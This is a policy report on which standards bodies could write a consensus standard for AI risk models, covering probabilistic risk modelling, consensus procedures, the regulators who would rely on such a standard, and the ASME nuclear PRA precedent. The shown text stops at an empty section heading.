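# Which standards bodies could write a consensus standard for AI risk models

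## What the standard would be and how to test a body that might write it

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time, increasingly estimate how likely their systems are to cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone break into a power grid or make a biological weapon. Governments have started to ask for such estimates. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's law SB 53 and the commitments that developers signed around the Seoul AI summit in 2024 all call for some form of risk assessment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that they largely leave the method open. The Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the phrase, and the field has not agreed on what it means.

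Standards bodies run the procedure by which people draft, ballot and publish standards. Several could write a standard for AI risk models: a professional society of engineers, the AI committee shared by the international organisations ISO and IEC, its European counterpart, the engineers' association IEEE, a US government institute working with a private committee, or a body run by the AI companies themselves. They differ in who gets a vote, how long they take and which governments accept the result. Choosing among them requires a clear idea of what the standard would contain and a fair way to compare the bodies.

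### What an AI risk model is

An AI risk model is a structured account of how an AI system could lead to harm, with estimates of how likely and how severe each path is. The approach comes from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), an engineering method that breaks accidents into sequences of events and assigns them probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI misuse by estimating four things: how many people or groups would try a given attack, how often each would try in a year, how likely each step of the attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. Multiplying these gives the expected damage per year. Modellers do this for attackers with and without AI, and the difference is the risk that the AI system adds.

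One example is a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The figures are fictional and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups that try | 50 | 80 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 5 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chance of then running the malware | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Chance of then escaping detection | 0.40 | 0.50 |
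| Chance that the victim then pays | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance that all four steps succeed | 0.03 | 0.0675 |
| Successful attacks per year | 6 | 27 |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $12 million | $54 million |

No single row changes dramatically, yet the expected damage rises four and a half times, because small gains multiply.

Real models replace each single figure with a range and sample from the ranges repeatedly to get a spread of outcomes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models of cyberattacks. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for one of them, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates at larger scale. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The human experts disagreed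 much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities. Where human and simulated experts differed, the simulated ones often predicted less added risk. The paper recommends against using the exact numbers for decisions for now.

### Why the final number is not enough

Adding ten percentage points to each of the four probabilities in the table's right-hand column, a change that a competent modeller might well defend, would raise the expected damage from $54 million a year to about $111 million. A regulator who received only the table's bottom line, $54 million, could not tell how close the model was to producing the higher figure.

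Dependence between steps can move the result just as far. Most current models treat the steps as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. For example, suppose two steps each have a 0.9 chance of success if the system turns out to be capable and a 0.1 chance if it doesn't, with even odds of either. Each step has an average chance of 0.5, so a modeller who assumes independence multiplies these and gets 0.25. But if the same capability drives both steps, their chances are either both 0.9 or both 0.1, and the average chance that both succeed is 0.41.

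Risk models also leave things out. The taxonomies that Murray and colleagues use for cyberattacks give 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. Many are implausible, and the cyber study modelled nine scenarios. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats comprehensiveness as a central challenge for the whole field. Participants in the workshop behind the Jackson paper suspected that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on risk. A lower bound is a poor basis for declaring a system safe enough to release, though it may be good enough for deciding which defence to fund first.

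Actuaries can check flood insurance models against records of floods, but AI risk modellers mostly cannot check theirs against events, because the catastrophes they model have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. Tests therefore have to examine how the model was built. Murray and colleagues sent one expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified along with the reasoning behind them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in the best-documented domain. Modellers can also vary each input to see which ones most affect the result, which shows where the model is fragile but cannot prove that it matches the world.

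The standard would concern technical adequacy, meaning whether a risk model is sound and complete enough for the decision that depends on it. As Jackson and colleagues argue, the same model can be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another, so a reader needs an agreed measure that takes the purpose into account. Otherwise each developer sets its own measure, and the reader cannot compare two developers' numbers.

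### What existing documents leave out

Developers already publish frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies that name dangerous capability levels and the safeguards each level triggers. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with general risk management standards such as ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894. It finds that the frameworks are specific to frontier AI and quick to change, but often leave implicit what "risk" means, why a threshold sits where it does, and how a test result translates into likelihood and severity. The standards have a mature vocabulary for all of this, but they are abstract, their design predates general-purpose AI, and their publishers update them slowly. ISO reviews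 its standards every five years, and IEC's review periods run from three to twelve years.

A framework might trigger safeguards when a system solves a certain hacking benchmark, and a risk management standard would tell the company to analyse likelihood, but neither offers a way to get from the benchmark score to the 0.45 in the ransomware table. Several of the memo's contributors work for standards organisations or for SaferAI, the non-profit behind the Murray models, so it is unsurprising that they favour more standardisation. But the gap is easy to confirm from the frameworks' reliance on capability thresholds, and the memo also credits the frameworks with features that the standards rarely have, such as stress-testing by outsiders.

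A standard for AI risk models would fill that gap with requirements for the model itself. It would cover which scenarios a model must include and how modellers justify omitting others, what evidence can support a probability, how to question experts and combine their answers, and when to account for dependence between steps. It would also cover how to express uncertainty, who reviews the work and when to redo it. Modellers would have to write down their assumptions. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) finds that current assessments often fail to do this. The requirements would depend on how the model is used, and would be stricter for a decision to release a system than for an internal ranking of safeguards. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a standard of this general kind for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) at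 nuclear plants.

Such a standard would cover whether a risk estimate is credible, not how much risk is acceptable. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the threshold for acceptable risk by requiring that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. A standard for risk models would address only whether an aircraft maker's calculation of its own failure rate is credible. Wisakanto and colleagues make the same separation in their method, which produces estimates that decision-makers then weigh against acceptance criteria. This separation affects the choice of body. Modelling specialists have a good claim to decide when dependence between steps matters, but no special claim to decide how many deaths or dollars in losses a society should tolerate. A standards committee that included a threshold in its text would be taking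 a decision that belongs to governments.

Methods for modelling AI risk still compete, so a standard that prescribed one technique today would probably be a mistake. Murray and colleagues estimate every step with a range, Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors choose among bands that span orders of magnitude, and another school builds networks of causes aimed at a particular threshold. The experts at the workshop expected several kinds of model to coexist and thought this was healthy. A standard could accommodate all of these methods if it prescribed properties instead, for example that the modeller must show how the result changes when the steps are dependent. Because the field is young, the standard would still need frequent revision, so a body's record on revisions deserves as much attention as its record on first editions.

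### What makes a standard a consensus standard

Any group can publish a document and call it a standard, but a consensus standard must be agreed under open, balanced procedures that require a response to objections and allow appeals. Three texts describe these requirements for different audiences.

The first is for governments that trade with one another. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives "international standards" a special status, and its members must in general use them as a basis for their own technical rules. The agreement does not list the bodies whose documents qualify. In 2000 the WTO committee in charge filled the gap with six principles, a decision that McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?*, rate as arguably its most important in two decades:

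- transparency: the body publishes its plans and drafts in time for comment;
- openness: relevant bodies from every WTO member can take part;
- impartiality and consensus: the procedure favours no supplier, country or region;
- effectiveness and relevance: the standard meets real regulatory or market needs;
- coherence: the body avoids duplicating other international standards;
- the development dimension: developing countries get a practical chance to participate.

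*Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, from ISO and IEC's joint committee for information technology (JTC 1), presents the committee's procedural rules as a safeguard for these six principles. That is a statement of intent, and the principles are loose, since they don't limit how many seats one industry may hold.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, tells US federal agencies in *Circular No. A-119, Revised*, to use voluntary consensus standards instead of standards the government writes for itself, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The revision, which took effect on 27 January 2016, defines a voluntary consensus standards body as one with openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus, which it describes as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity". The preamble says agencies can still use other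 private standards that suit their needs better, particularly for emerging technologies (OMB, 2016). So a document from an industry group without these attributes could still reach US regulation, though it would start from a weaker position. The circular also advises that standards for measurement and terminology usually need less scrutiny than standards based on less objective factors. A standard for AI risk models would contain a lot of expert judgement, so an agency should expect to scrutinise it closely.

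The most detailed rules come from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation that approves the procedures of US standards developers. Under its *Essential Requirements* (ANSI, 2025), participation must be open to everyone with a direct and material interest, without undue financial barriers, and voting rights must not depend on membership of any organisation. A developer must try to resolve every objection that comes with comments, tell the objector in writing what it decided and why, and put unresolved objections before the voting committee, whose members can then change their votes. Objectors can appeal on procedure, including on whether a technical point got a fair hearing. ANSI's example of sufficient agreement is a vote in which a majority of the committee takes part and two-thirds of those voting, excluding abstentions, approve. ANSI (2026) confirmed in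 February that this edition remains in effect unchanged.

ANSI also sets numerical limits for balance, the rule that no single interest group may dominate the voting committee. No interest category should hold more than one-third of the seats on a committee for safety-related standards, or a majority on any other committee. A 24-seat committee could therefore include up to eight people from AI developers if its standard is safety-related, and up to twelve if it is not. Whoever sets up a committee for AI risk models should therefore establish at the start that its work is safety-related.

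ANSI's numerical criteria for balance are less binding than they seem, since ANSI describes them only as the "historical" criteria. A committee that misses them must reach out to the missing interests but can keep working in the meantime. ANSI's executive council can also approve a different formula, and nobody has to test for dominance unless an interested party complains in writing. Balance also depends on how members are categorized. ANSI requires developers to consider at least producers, users and a general interest group, but a cloud company that resells a frontier model might count as a user while sharing most of the producer's interests. Outside the ANSI system, balance is even less clearly defined. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) found no generally accepted definition, and sometimes dramatic differences in how bodies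 apply the term. A body's assurance that its committees are balanced is therefore weak evidence without a count of the seats each interest holds.

### Five tests

The procedural texts set only minimum requirements. A body can meet all of them and still take six years to write a standard, or have no one who has tested a frontier system. Five tests cover what a person choosing a body needs to know, and each uses something that can be counted.

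| Test | What to measure | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months from approval of the project to publication | Public project notices and publication dates |
| Expertise | Members who have built risk models or tested frontier systems, and how many of them are independent of developers | Committee rosters, matched with published work |
| Openness to civil society | Who may join, vote and read drafts, and at what cost | Membership rules and fee schedules |
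| International legitimacy | Which governments accept the result | Laws, regulators' guidance and purchasing rules |
| Exposure to industry capture | Developers' share of seats, drafting roles and funding | Rosters by employer and sponsor, lists of editors, accounts |

A body's speed should be measured from the date it approves the project, because the date drafting began is open to argument. ANSI's system makes this easy, since accredited developers must announce new projects publicly. National adoptions of finished ISO texts should be compared separately from newly written standards, because they take far less work. The test should also include the time a body needs for a revision, because a standard that describes acceptable evidence will go out of date as the evidence does. According to Murray and colleagues, evidence from red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out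 of a system, quickly goes out of date as new systems appear.

The expertise test counts people who have done risk modeling, such as estimating the probability of a step in an attack, because even a committee of distinguished computer scientists may include no one who has. A member counts as independent if no developer pays their salary or funds their committee work. ANSI's rules help here because they classify members, including consultants, by the interests of their employer or sponsor, and let interested parties request each member's affiliation and category.

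Civil society groups (consumer, labour, rights, safety and other public-interest groups) need the right to join, to vote and to read drafts. Standards bodies often grant some of these rights without the others. OMB lists fee structures and modes of participation among the barriers that can shut out small firms, public-interest groups and the general public. Even a group that pays no fee may have to release a specialist for dozens of meetings over several years, and few can spare one.

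A standard can have more or less legitimacy with governments. Under EU law, a company that follows a harmonised standard (one that the European Commission requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal) can be presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A regulator elsewhere may endorse a standard with exceptions, or only mention it in guidance. A standard can be labelled "international" without any of this recognition, and acceptance by the few governments with frontier developers in their territory may matter more than acceptance by many others.

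A standard is captured when the companies it is meant to constrain control its content. The share of seats those companies hold is the easiest sign of capture to count, but perhaps the least revealing. The editor of a draft chooses the wording that everyone else must argue against, and a funder can decide which projects get staff. Cases of capture in other industries suggest checking first who edits the drafts and who funds the work.

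### When the experts work for the companies

The tests conflict with one another. Openness slows a body down because answering every objection takes months. The hardest conflict is between having expertise and avoiding capture, because the people who know frontier systems best mostly work for the developers. A head count could disprove that presumption, but it is a strong one because developers see their systems before release and hold the usage data that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* counts among the evidence a risk model must integrate. People who understand both AI development and a field such as biosecurity are rare anywhere, and participants in a workshop convened by Jackson and colleagues considered them necessary for meaningful estimates.

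Suppose a committee of twelve has to write the clause on dependence between steps, and ten qualified people are willing to serve, seven of whom work for developers. Under the one-third rule, the committee takes four of the seven, all three independents, and five members from user companies and public-interest groups who have never built a risk model. This balances the votes, but the four developer employees will probably write the first draft, because they know from unpublished tests how strongly their systems' skills rise together. They also know that a strict clause would raise their employers' risk estimates and could delay a release. Even if they are honest, the clause could come out lenient, since they may sincerely believe that a strict version is impractical, and nobody else on the committee has the data to argue. But if the committee excluded them, it might require a calculation for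 which no developer records the inputs, or miss a way of gaming tests that insiders would have recognised.

The conflict is less severe than it first looks. The job requires knowledge of the systems, which insiders mostly hold, and knowledge of how to build a risk model, which outsiders also have. The contributors to the nine cyber models came from SaferAI, RAND, Cisco, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities and research groups, with no frontier developer among their listed affiliations. Their distance from developers limited their evidence, so they had to infer the effect of AI from two public benchmarks. A committee could have people like these draft the standard and call developers as witnesses, who would have to answer questions and supply data but would hold only a minority of the votes. This would require funding for the independent drafters and a way to make the companies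 answer, and consensus procedures guarantee neither.

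## Identifying who will rely on the standard

Some governments give legal weight only to standards from a few named bodies, while others accept standards from almost any body. Only three bodies, none of them American, could publish a standard for AI risk models that European law would recognise, whereas developers could cite one from any of dozens of bodies in the safety documents they publish in California. A sponsor should therefore identify the standard's users before choosing a body. These users are the regulators, auditors or exchanges that will decide whether to rely on a developer's risk estimate. A sponsor who first picks a body for its good experts or fast procedure may end up with a sound standard that the intended users have no legal way to use.

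### The European Union

Article 40 of the EU's AI Act gives companies with high-risk AI systems or general-purpose models a legal benefit, called the presumption of conformity, if they follow a harmonised standard. The European Commission, in its published answers to questions about AI standards, describes this benefit as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. If a developer follows the standard, a regulator who still has doubts must prove that something is wrong, whereas a developer that follows some other document, however good, has to argue from the text of the law that its risk model is adequate.

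The presumption of conformity covers only the duties that the standard covers. A harmonised standard for risk models could cover the duty to assess systemic risks, the EU AI Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose models. A developer that followed it would still have to show that it had protected its model against theft.

Only CEN, CENELEC (for electrical engineering) and ETSI (for telecommunications) can write a harmonised standard. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, lists them in an annex. The Commission first sends them a request specifying which legal requirements the standard should cover. If they accept, their committee drafts the text, and Commission officials attend meetings but don't draft. After publication, the Commission checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A European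 standard brings the presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it.

Other bodies can still supply the content. CEN can adopt an ISO standard in full under an agreement between the two organisations, and the European Commission prefers to build on international standards where they fit the law. The Commission requested a new standard for the quality management system that the AI Act requires because ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, had different goals and definitions. The same could easily happen to a standard for risk models. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can include a company's commercial objectives, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. A committee outside Europe that hopes for later European adoption should consult the Act when drafting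 its definitions.

This route is still hypothetical for frontier AI. The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity, and those now in preparation cover high-risk systems, such as AI that sorts job applications or runs inside a medical device. Developers of general-purpose models instead have a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission has endorsed but which does not carry the presumption of conformity. Article 55 of the Act lets a developer whose model poses systemic risk use the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

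Signatories to the Code promise "state of the art" risk modelling. Its glossary defines the phrase only in general terms, as the leading edge of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, so the Commission's AI Office still has to decide which methods satisfy it. A consensus standard from a professional society or from ISO and IEC would be useful evidence, though the AI Office could disagree with it or accept a different method. The need already exists, because the duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 and, under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine their developers began a year later.

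The Commission can also set technical requirements itself. Article 41 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, allows it to write common specifications, which are technical requirements in EU law that carry the same presumption as a harmonised standard. But it must first have requested a standard. It can then act if the standards bodies refuse, miss the deadline, or deliver a text that departs from the request or neglects fundamental rights, and if it does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time. The Commission therefore cannot write common specifications for general-purpose models unless it has requested a standard on them. If it does write them, nothing in Article 41 stops it from taking the technical content from a document that an outside body has already written.

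Late standards are one reason the law's main requirements for high-risk systems have been postponed. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The legislators' compromise text of May 2026, which the Council of the European Union circulated as *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the change partly to delays in preparing standards and partly to delays in setting up national authorities and conformity checks. The new dates matter to a standard on frontier risk models mainly because JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that would probably receive any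 new request, still has to finish the high-risk standards. Neither date is a deadline for the frontier standard itself.

### California and the states that followed it

California's *SB 53* (2025) accepts a much wider range of documents. It requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The law doesn't define these three kinds of document. An American National Standard from a professional society, an ISO text and a guide from an industry group all seem to qualify, and a developer could choose the least demanding.

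The clause requires only a description, so a developer could probably comply by writing that it had studied a standard for risk models, followed the clauses on expert judgement and rejected the one on dependence between steps. But the law also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks and forbids materially false statements about that compliance, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty. A developer whose framework promises to follow a standard in full is therefore legally bound to do so.

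For a developer that claims to follow the standard, precise requirements matter more than which body publishes it. How tightly the claim binds the developer depends on the standard's wording, because the ban on false statements exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. If the standard calls for "appropriate treatment of dependence", almost any developer could reasonably believe that it had complied. If the standard instead tells modellers to recalculate the result with dependent steps and report both figures, a developer that never ran the second calculation could not reasonably believe that it had complied.

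California's Office of Emergency Services has the most direct use for a common measure. State law requires large developers to send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Without a common measure, the office would struggle to tell whether two developers' results differed because of their models or because of how they assessed them. The California Legislature called for "standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings but let each developer choose its own standard.

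Developers must review these frameworks at least once a year, so a new standard could enter them fairly quickly. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will also advise on whether to redefine the law's scope. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists national and international standards among the things this advice should reflect.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53 by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends leaving so much to the companies, on the grounds that developers hold much of the technical expertise and AI changes so fast that a premature rule could entrench a bad policy. The law therefore leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and leaves government to verify their claims. Singer and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its evaluation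 and assessment ecosystem, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and respond to the prospect of AI that fully automates AI research. Their case against early rules is a good reason not to prescribe a modelling technique, but it is weaker against a standard for technical adequacy, because officials can't verify a risk estimate without some prior agreement on what makes one sound.

California has begun to set up a system for verifying AI safety. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes two laws signed that September. SB 813 sets up certification for independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks, and AB 1405 regulates AI auditors through a state registry and rules on their independence. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. If a developer volunteers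 for one under SB 813, it receives a document that is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability in a later lawsuit, so courts might also use the standard. According to Moses, the criteria that verifiers must meet are due on 1 May 2027, and the registry starts in 2029. Those criteria cover who is fit to verify, so the state could certify its first verifiers before anyone has agreed what they should require of a risk model.

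California may soon become more selective about standards. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement of 18 November from the governor's office, recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and that independent testing and verification become mandatory throughout training, development and deployment. If legislators agree, California could write the baseline itself or adopt a consensus standard by reference. It would be easier to adopt one from a body with balanced committees and a public record of how it answered objections. Whether any of this will happen is uncertain. Moses notes that new California bills usually don't take effect until the following January, and that a US Justice Department task force is targeting the state's AI laws.

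New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI). New York's bill was originally stricter. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), described it as requiring reasonable safeguards and barring the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Singer and colleagues describe both states' frameworks as inspired by SB 53, so each probably has a clause on standards about as loose as California's. A sponsor counting on New York should confirm this in the final text of the law.

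### The White House accord and its auditors

No federal law tells frontier developers which standard to use. The nearest thing is a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies should establish:

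- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives reports from everyone involved.

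The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. For now the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

In early December the White House published dates for the companies to meet (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish. The sequence is awkward because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for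 the auditor to apply, and it writes those standards itself.

An audit compares something with criteria. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than financial audits, allows practitioners to accept a job only if the criteria are suitable, which includes being complete and neutral, and available to the report's readers. An auditor who receives the ransomware model described earlier, with its estimate of $54 million in damage a year, can confirm that the arithmetic is right, that the 0.45 chance of getting into the network came from the experts named in the file, and that the company followed its own procedure. But if the modeller treated the four steps as independent, the auditor has no agreed document that defines this as a defect. The company can reply that it is a matter of opinion and hire an auditor with a different view the next year. Meanwhile, a second company's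 auditor may approve a model that does account for dependence, and the public would see clean reports for both models even though their estimates can't be compared.

More auditors will probably face this problem, since California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, as Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Advocates of federal legislation have noticed the lack of standards too. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* treats independent assurance as a check that developers meet standards, which presupposes that the standards exist. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal oversight, warns that without them "examiners can't enforce" anything. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Energy Department's laboratories and several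 security and health agencies publish AI hazard levels, each with required safeguards, within six months, much as the government does for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Examiners would still need a sound risk model to assign a system to a level.

A future federal law might also rule out some standards bodies. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, ARI and more than a dozen other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media, asked for a law that would require independent audits and have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Read strictly, this would exclude every private standards body. ARI's proposal in its 2025 paper was less restrictive, because agencies could start formal standard-setting processes and hold companies to the results. An agency could satisfy both the letter and the paper by endorsing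 a standard written by a balanced private committee, as the US nuclear regulator does, while deciding for itself what is binding. OMB's circular would steer the agency towards a consensus standard anyway. The groups that signed the letter would oppose a standard from a body run by AI developers, however good its content.

No consensus body can meet the January date, so the first audits will have to use company criteria or the auditors' own. Developers will then build their record-keeping around those criteria, and a later committee that wants something stricter will have to justify the cost of changing that record-keeping. A public draft during 2027, even one that no committee has voted on, would give auditors independent criteria to cite before developers settle on their record-keeping.

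### A stock exchange as a private route

Stock exchange listing rules could create another user of the standard without an act of Congress. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026), a press release of 1 December, announces proposals that would require public reporting and an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards. US law treats stock exchanges as self-regulatory organisations, bodies that an industry funds and partly runs to set and enforce rules for their members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates them, generally must approve or reject a proposed exchange rule within 240 days of publishing it.

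A listing rule at the Long-Term Stock Exchange would reach few companies, because it would bind only those that list there, and the exchange is tiny beside Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange. The rule would matter mostly if a larger exchange copied it or investors began to expect the examination from companies listed elsewhere. The examiners would need criteria, just as the accord's auditors do. No law confines an exchange to particular standards bodies, so it could propose whichever credible standard appeared first.

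### What each user accepts, and when

| User | Bodies whose standards it accepts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, for general-purpose models | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, at its request, for the presumption of conformity; any body as evidence of the state of the art | Duties already apply; no date for a standard |
| EU authorities, for high-risk systems | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, at the Commission's request | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
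| California, under SB 53 | Any national or international body, or an industry group | Each developer's yearly framework review |
| California's independent verifiers | Open; the governor's office wants the state to set the baseline | 1 May 2027, for the criteria on who may verify |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Any, including the developer itself | 31 December 2026 for hiring; 31 January 2027 for internal standards |
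| Long-Term Stock Exchange | Any, subject to SEC approval of its rules | Within 240 days of the SEC publishing the proposal |

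## The professional society route and the ASME nuclear precedent

Professional societies are a realistic choice because California and the auditors under the White House accord are free to use their standards. Two such societies, ASME and the American Nuclear Society (ANS), publish the US standard for PRA at nuclear plants, which is the closest precedent for a standard on AI risk models. ASME took 51 months to produce the first edition, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the plants, took another 22 months to endorse it on a trial basis.

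### Why the regulator wanted a standard

The NRC committed itself to wider use of PRA in an August 1995 policy statement, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995). Plant owners had risk studies, but nobody could easily tell the good ones from the bad. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, published a critical report on them in August 2000, and its engineer David Lochbaum defended the report before the NRC's reactor safety advisers (*476th Meeting Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2000). He feared that an owner who wanted to change a plant could adjust the model's inputs until the model showed no added risk. George Apostolakis, the advisers' vice chairman, told him he was "absolutely right" to worry, and said that some studies had been more optimistic than the state of knowledge justified. Another adviser, Mario Bonaca,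 said that two teams assessing the same plant would get different results, which was why the advisers disliked a single bottom-line number. An AI developer could adjust the 0.45 in the ransomware table in the way Lochbaum described.

Groups of reactor owners were already running a programme of peer reviews, and in April 2000 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, submitted its guide to these reviews to the NRC. Meanwhile the Commission had told its staff to develop standards with industry and professional societies instead of adopting new rules, and ASME had volunteered to write one for PRA. Shirley Ann Jackson (1999), then the NRC's chairman, said in her speech *ASME Standard for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that PRA quality was the concern the Commission raised most often. She expected a good standard to make owners' submissions more consistent and reduce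 the need for extensive NRC review.

### Two drafts and a rescue

ASME started work on its standard in January 1998, according to a letter from the NRC's research director, Thadani (2001). A project team of experts wrote the text, and a separate, balanced committee would vote on it. The first public draft, numbered 10, came out 13 months later and drew 49 responses containing more than 2,000 comments. Many people found it too prescriptive. Ron Simard, who chaired the project team, told the NRC's advisers that someone had counted how often the word "shall" appeared (transcript in NRC, *Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, 2000). The team rewrote the draft to be more flexible and published it as draft 12 in June 2000.

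The NRC's staff answered with about 70 pages of objections and concluded that draft 12 did not address PRA quality. Draft 10 had required owners to use data from their own plant to estimate how unreliable their equipment was, and draft 12 dropped this requirement. Another chapter let an owner substitute a "supplementary analysis" for any technical requirement, so that, as Mary Drouin of the NRC staff put it, "you ended up without a standard". The draft had become weaker even though Drouin was on ASME's project team, and it then improved because the NRC could decline to use it.

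ASME then appointed a task group of eight, some proposed by the industry and some by the NRC, which met for two days in September 2000. The two sides had first agreed on a list of objectives for the standard. Graham Wallis, one of the advisers, asked why nobody had written such a list before the first draft, and Drouin conceded that it would probably have helped. The task group also objected to the words "may" and "consider" in requirements, because they permit almost anything. They would cause the same problem in an AI standard that a developer promises to follow under California's law.

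The task group's most useful fix was to the standard's levels of strictness. Draft 12 defined three categories of requirements by what the owner wanted to use the model for. This didn't work, because a single use could need detailed modelling of one part of the plant and only rough modelling of another. The group redefined the categories by the model's scope and detail, its reliance on plant-specific data, and its realism. Category I became the minimum for anything worth calling a PRA, and Category II was current good practice. The regulator would decide which category a given decision needed. Committees writing an AI standard will be tempted to repeat Draft 12's mistake, for example with one set of clauses for "release decisions" and another for "internal ranking". It would probably be better to grade the parts of the model separately and let whoever relies on it decide which grade is enough.

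In June 2000, ASME hoped to finish the standard around the end of the year. The Commission pressed for another round of public comment, and ASME issued the standard on 5 April 2002, more than a year late.

| Step | Date | Months since ASME started |
|---|---|---|
| NRC policy statement on PRA | August 1995 | 29 before |
| ASME starts work | January 1998 | 0 |
| First public draft | February 1999 | 13 |
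| Second public draft | June 2000 | 29 |
| First edition | April 2002 | 51 |
| NRC endorsement for trial use | February 2004 | 73 |
| NRC endorsement after the trial | January 2007 | 108 |
| NRC endorsement of the 2009 combined text | March 2009 | 134 |
| Full replacement of the standard | May 2022 | 292 |
| Current edition | March 2024 | 314 |

### Filling the gaps and keeping up to date

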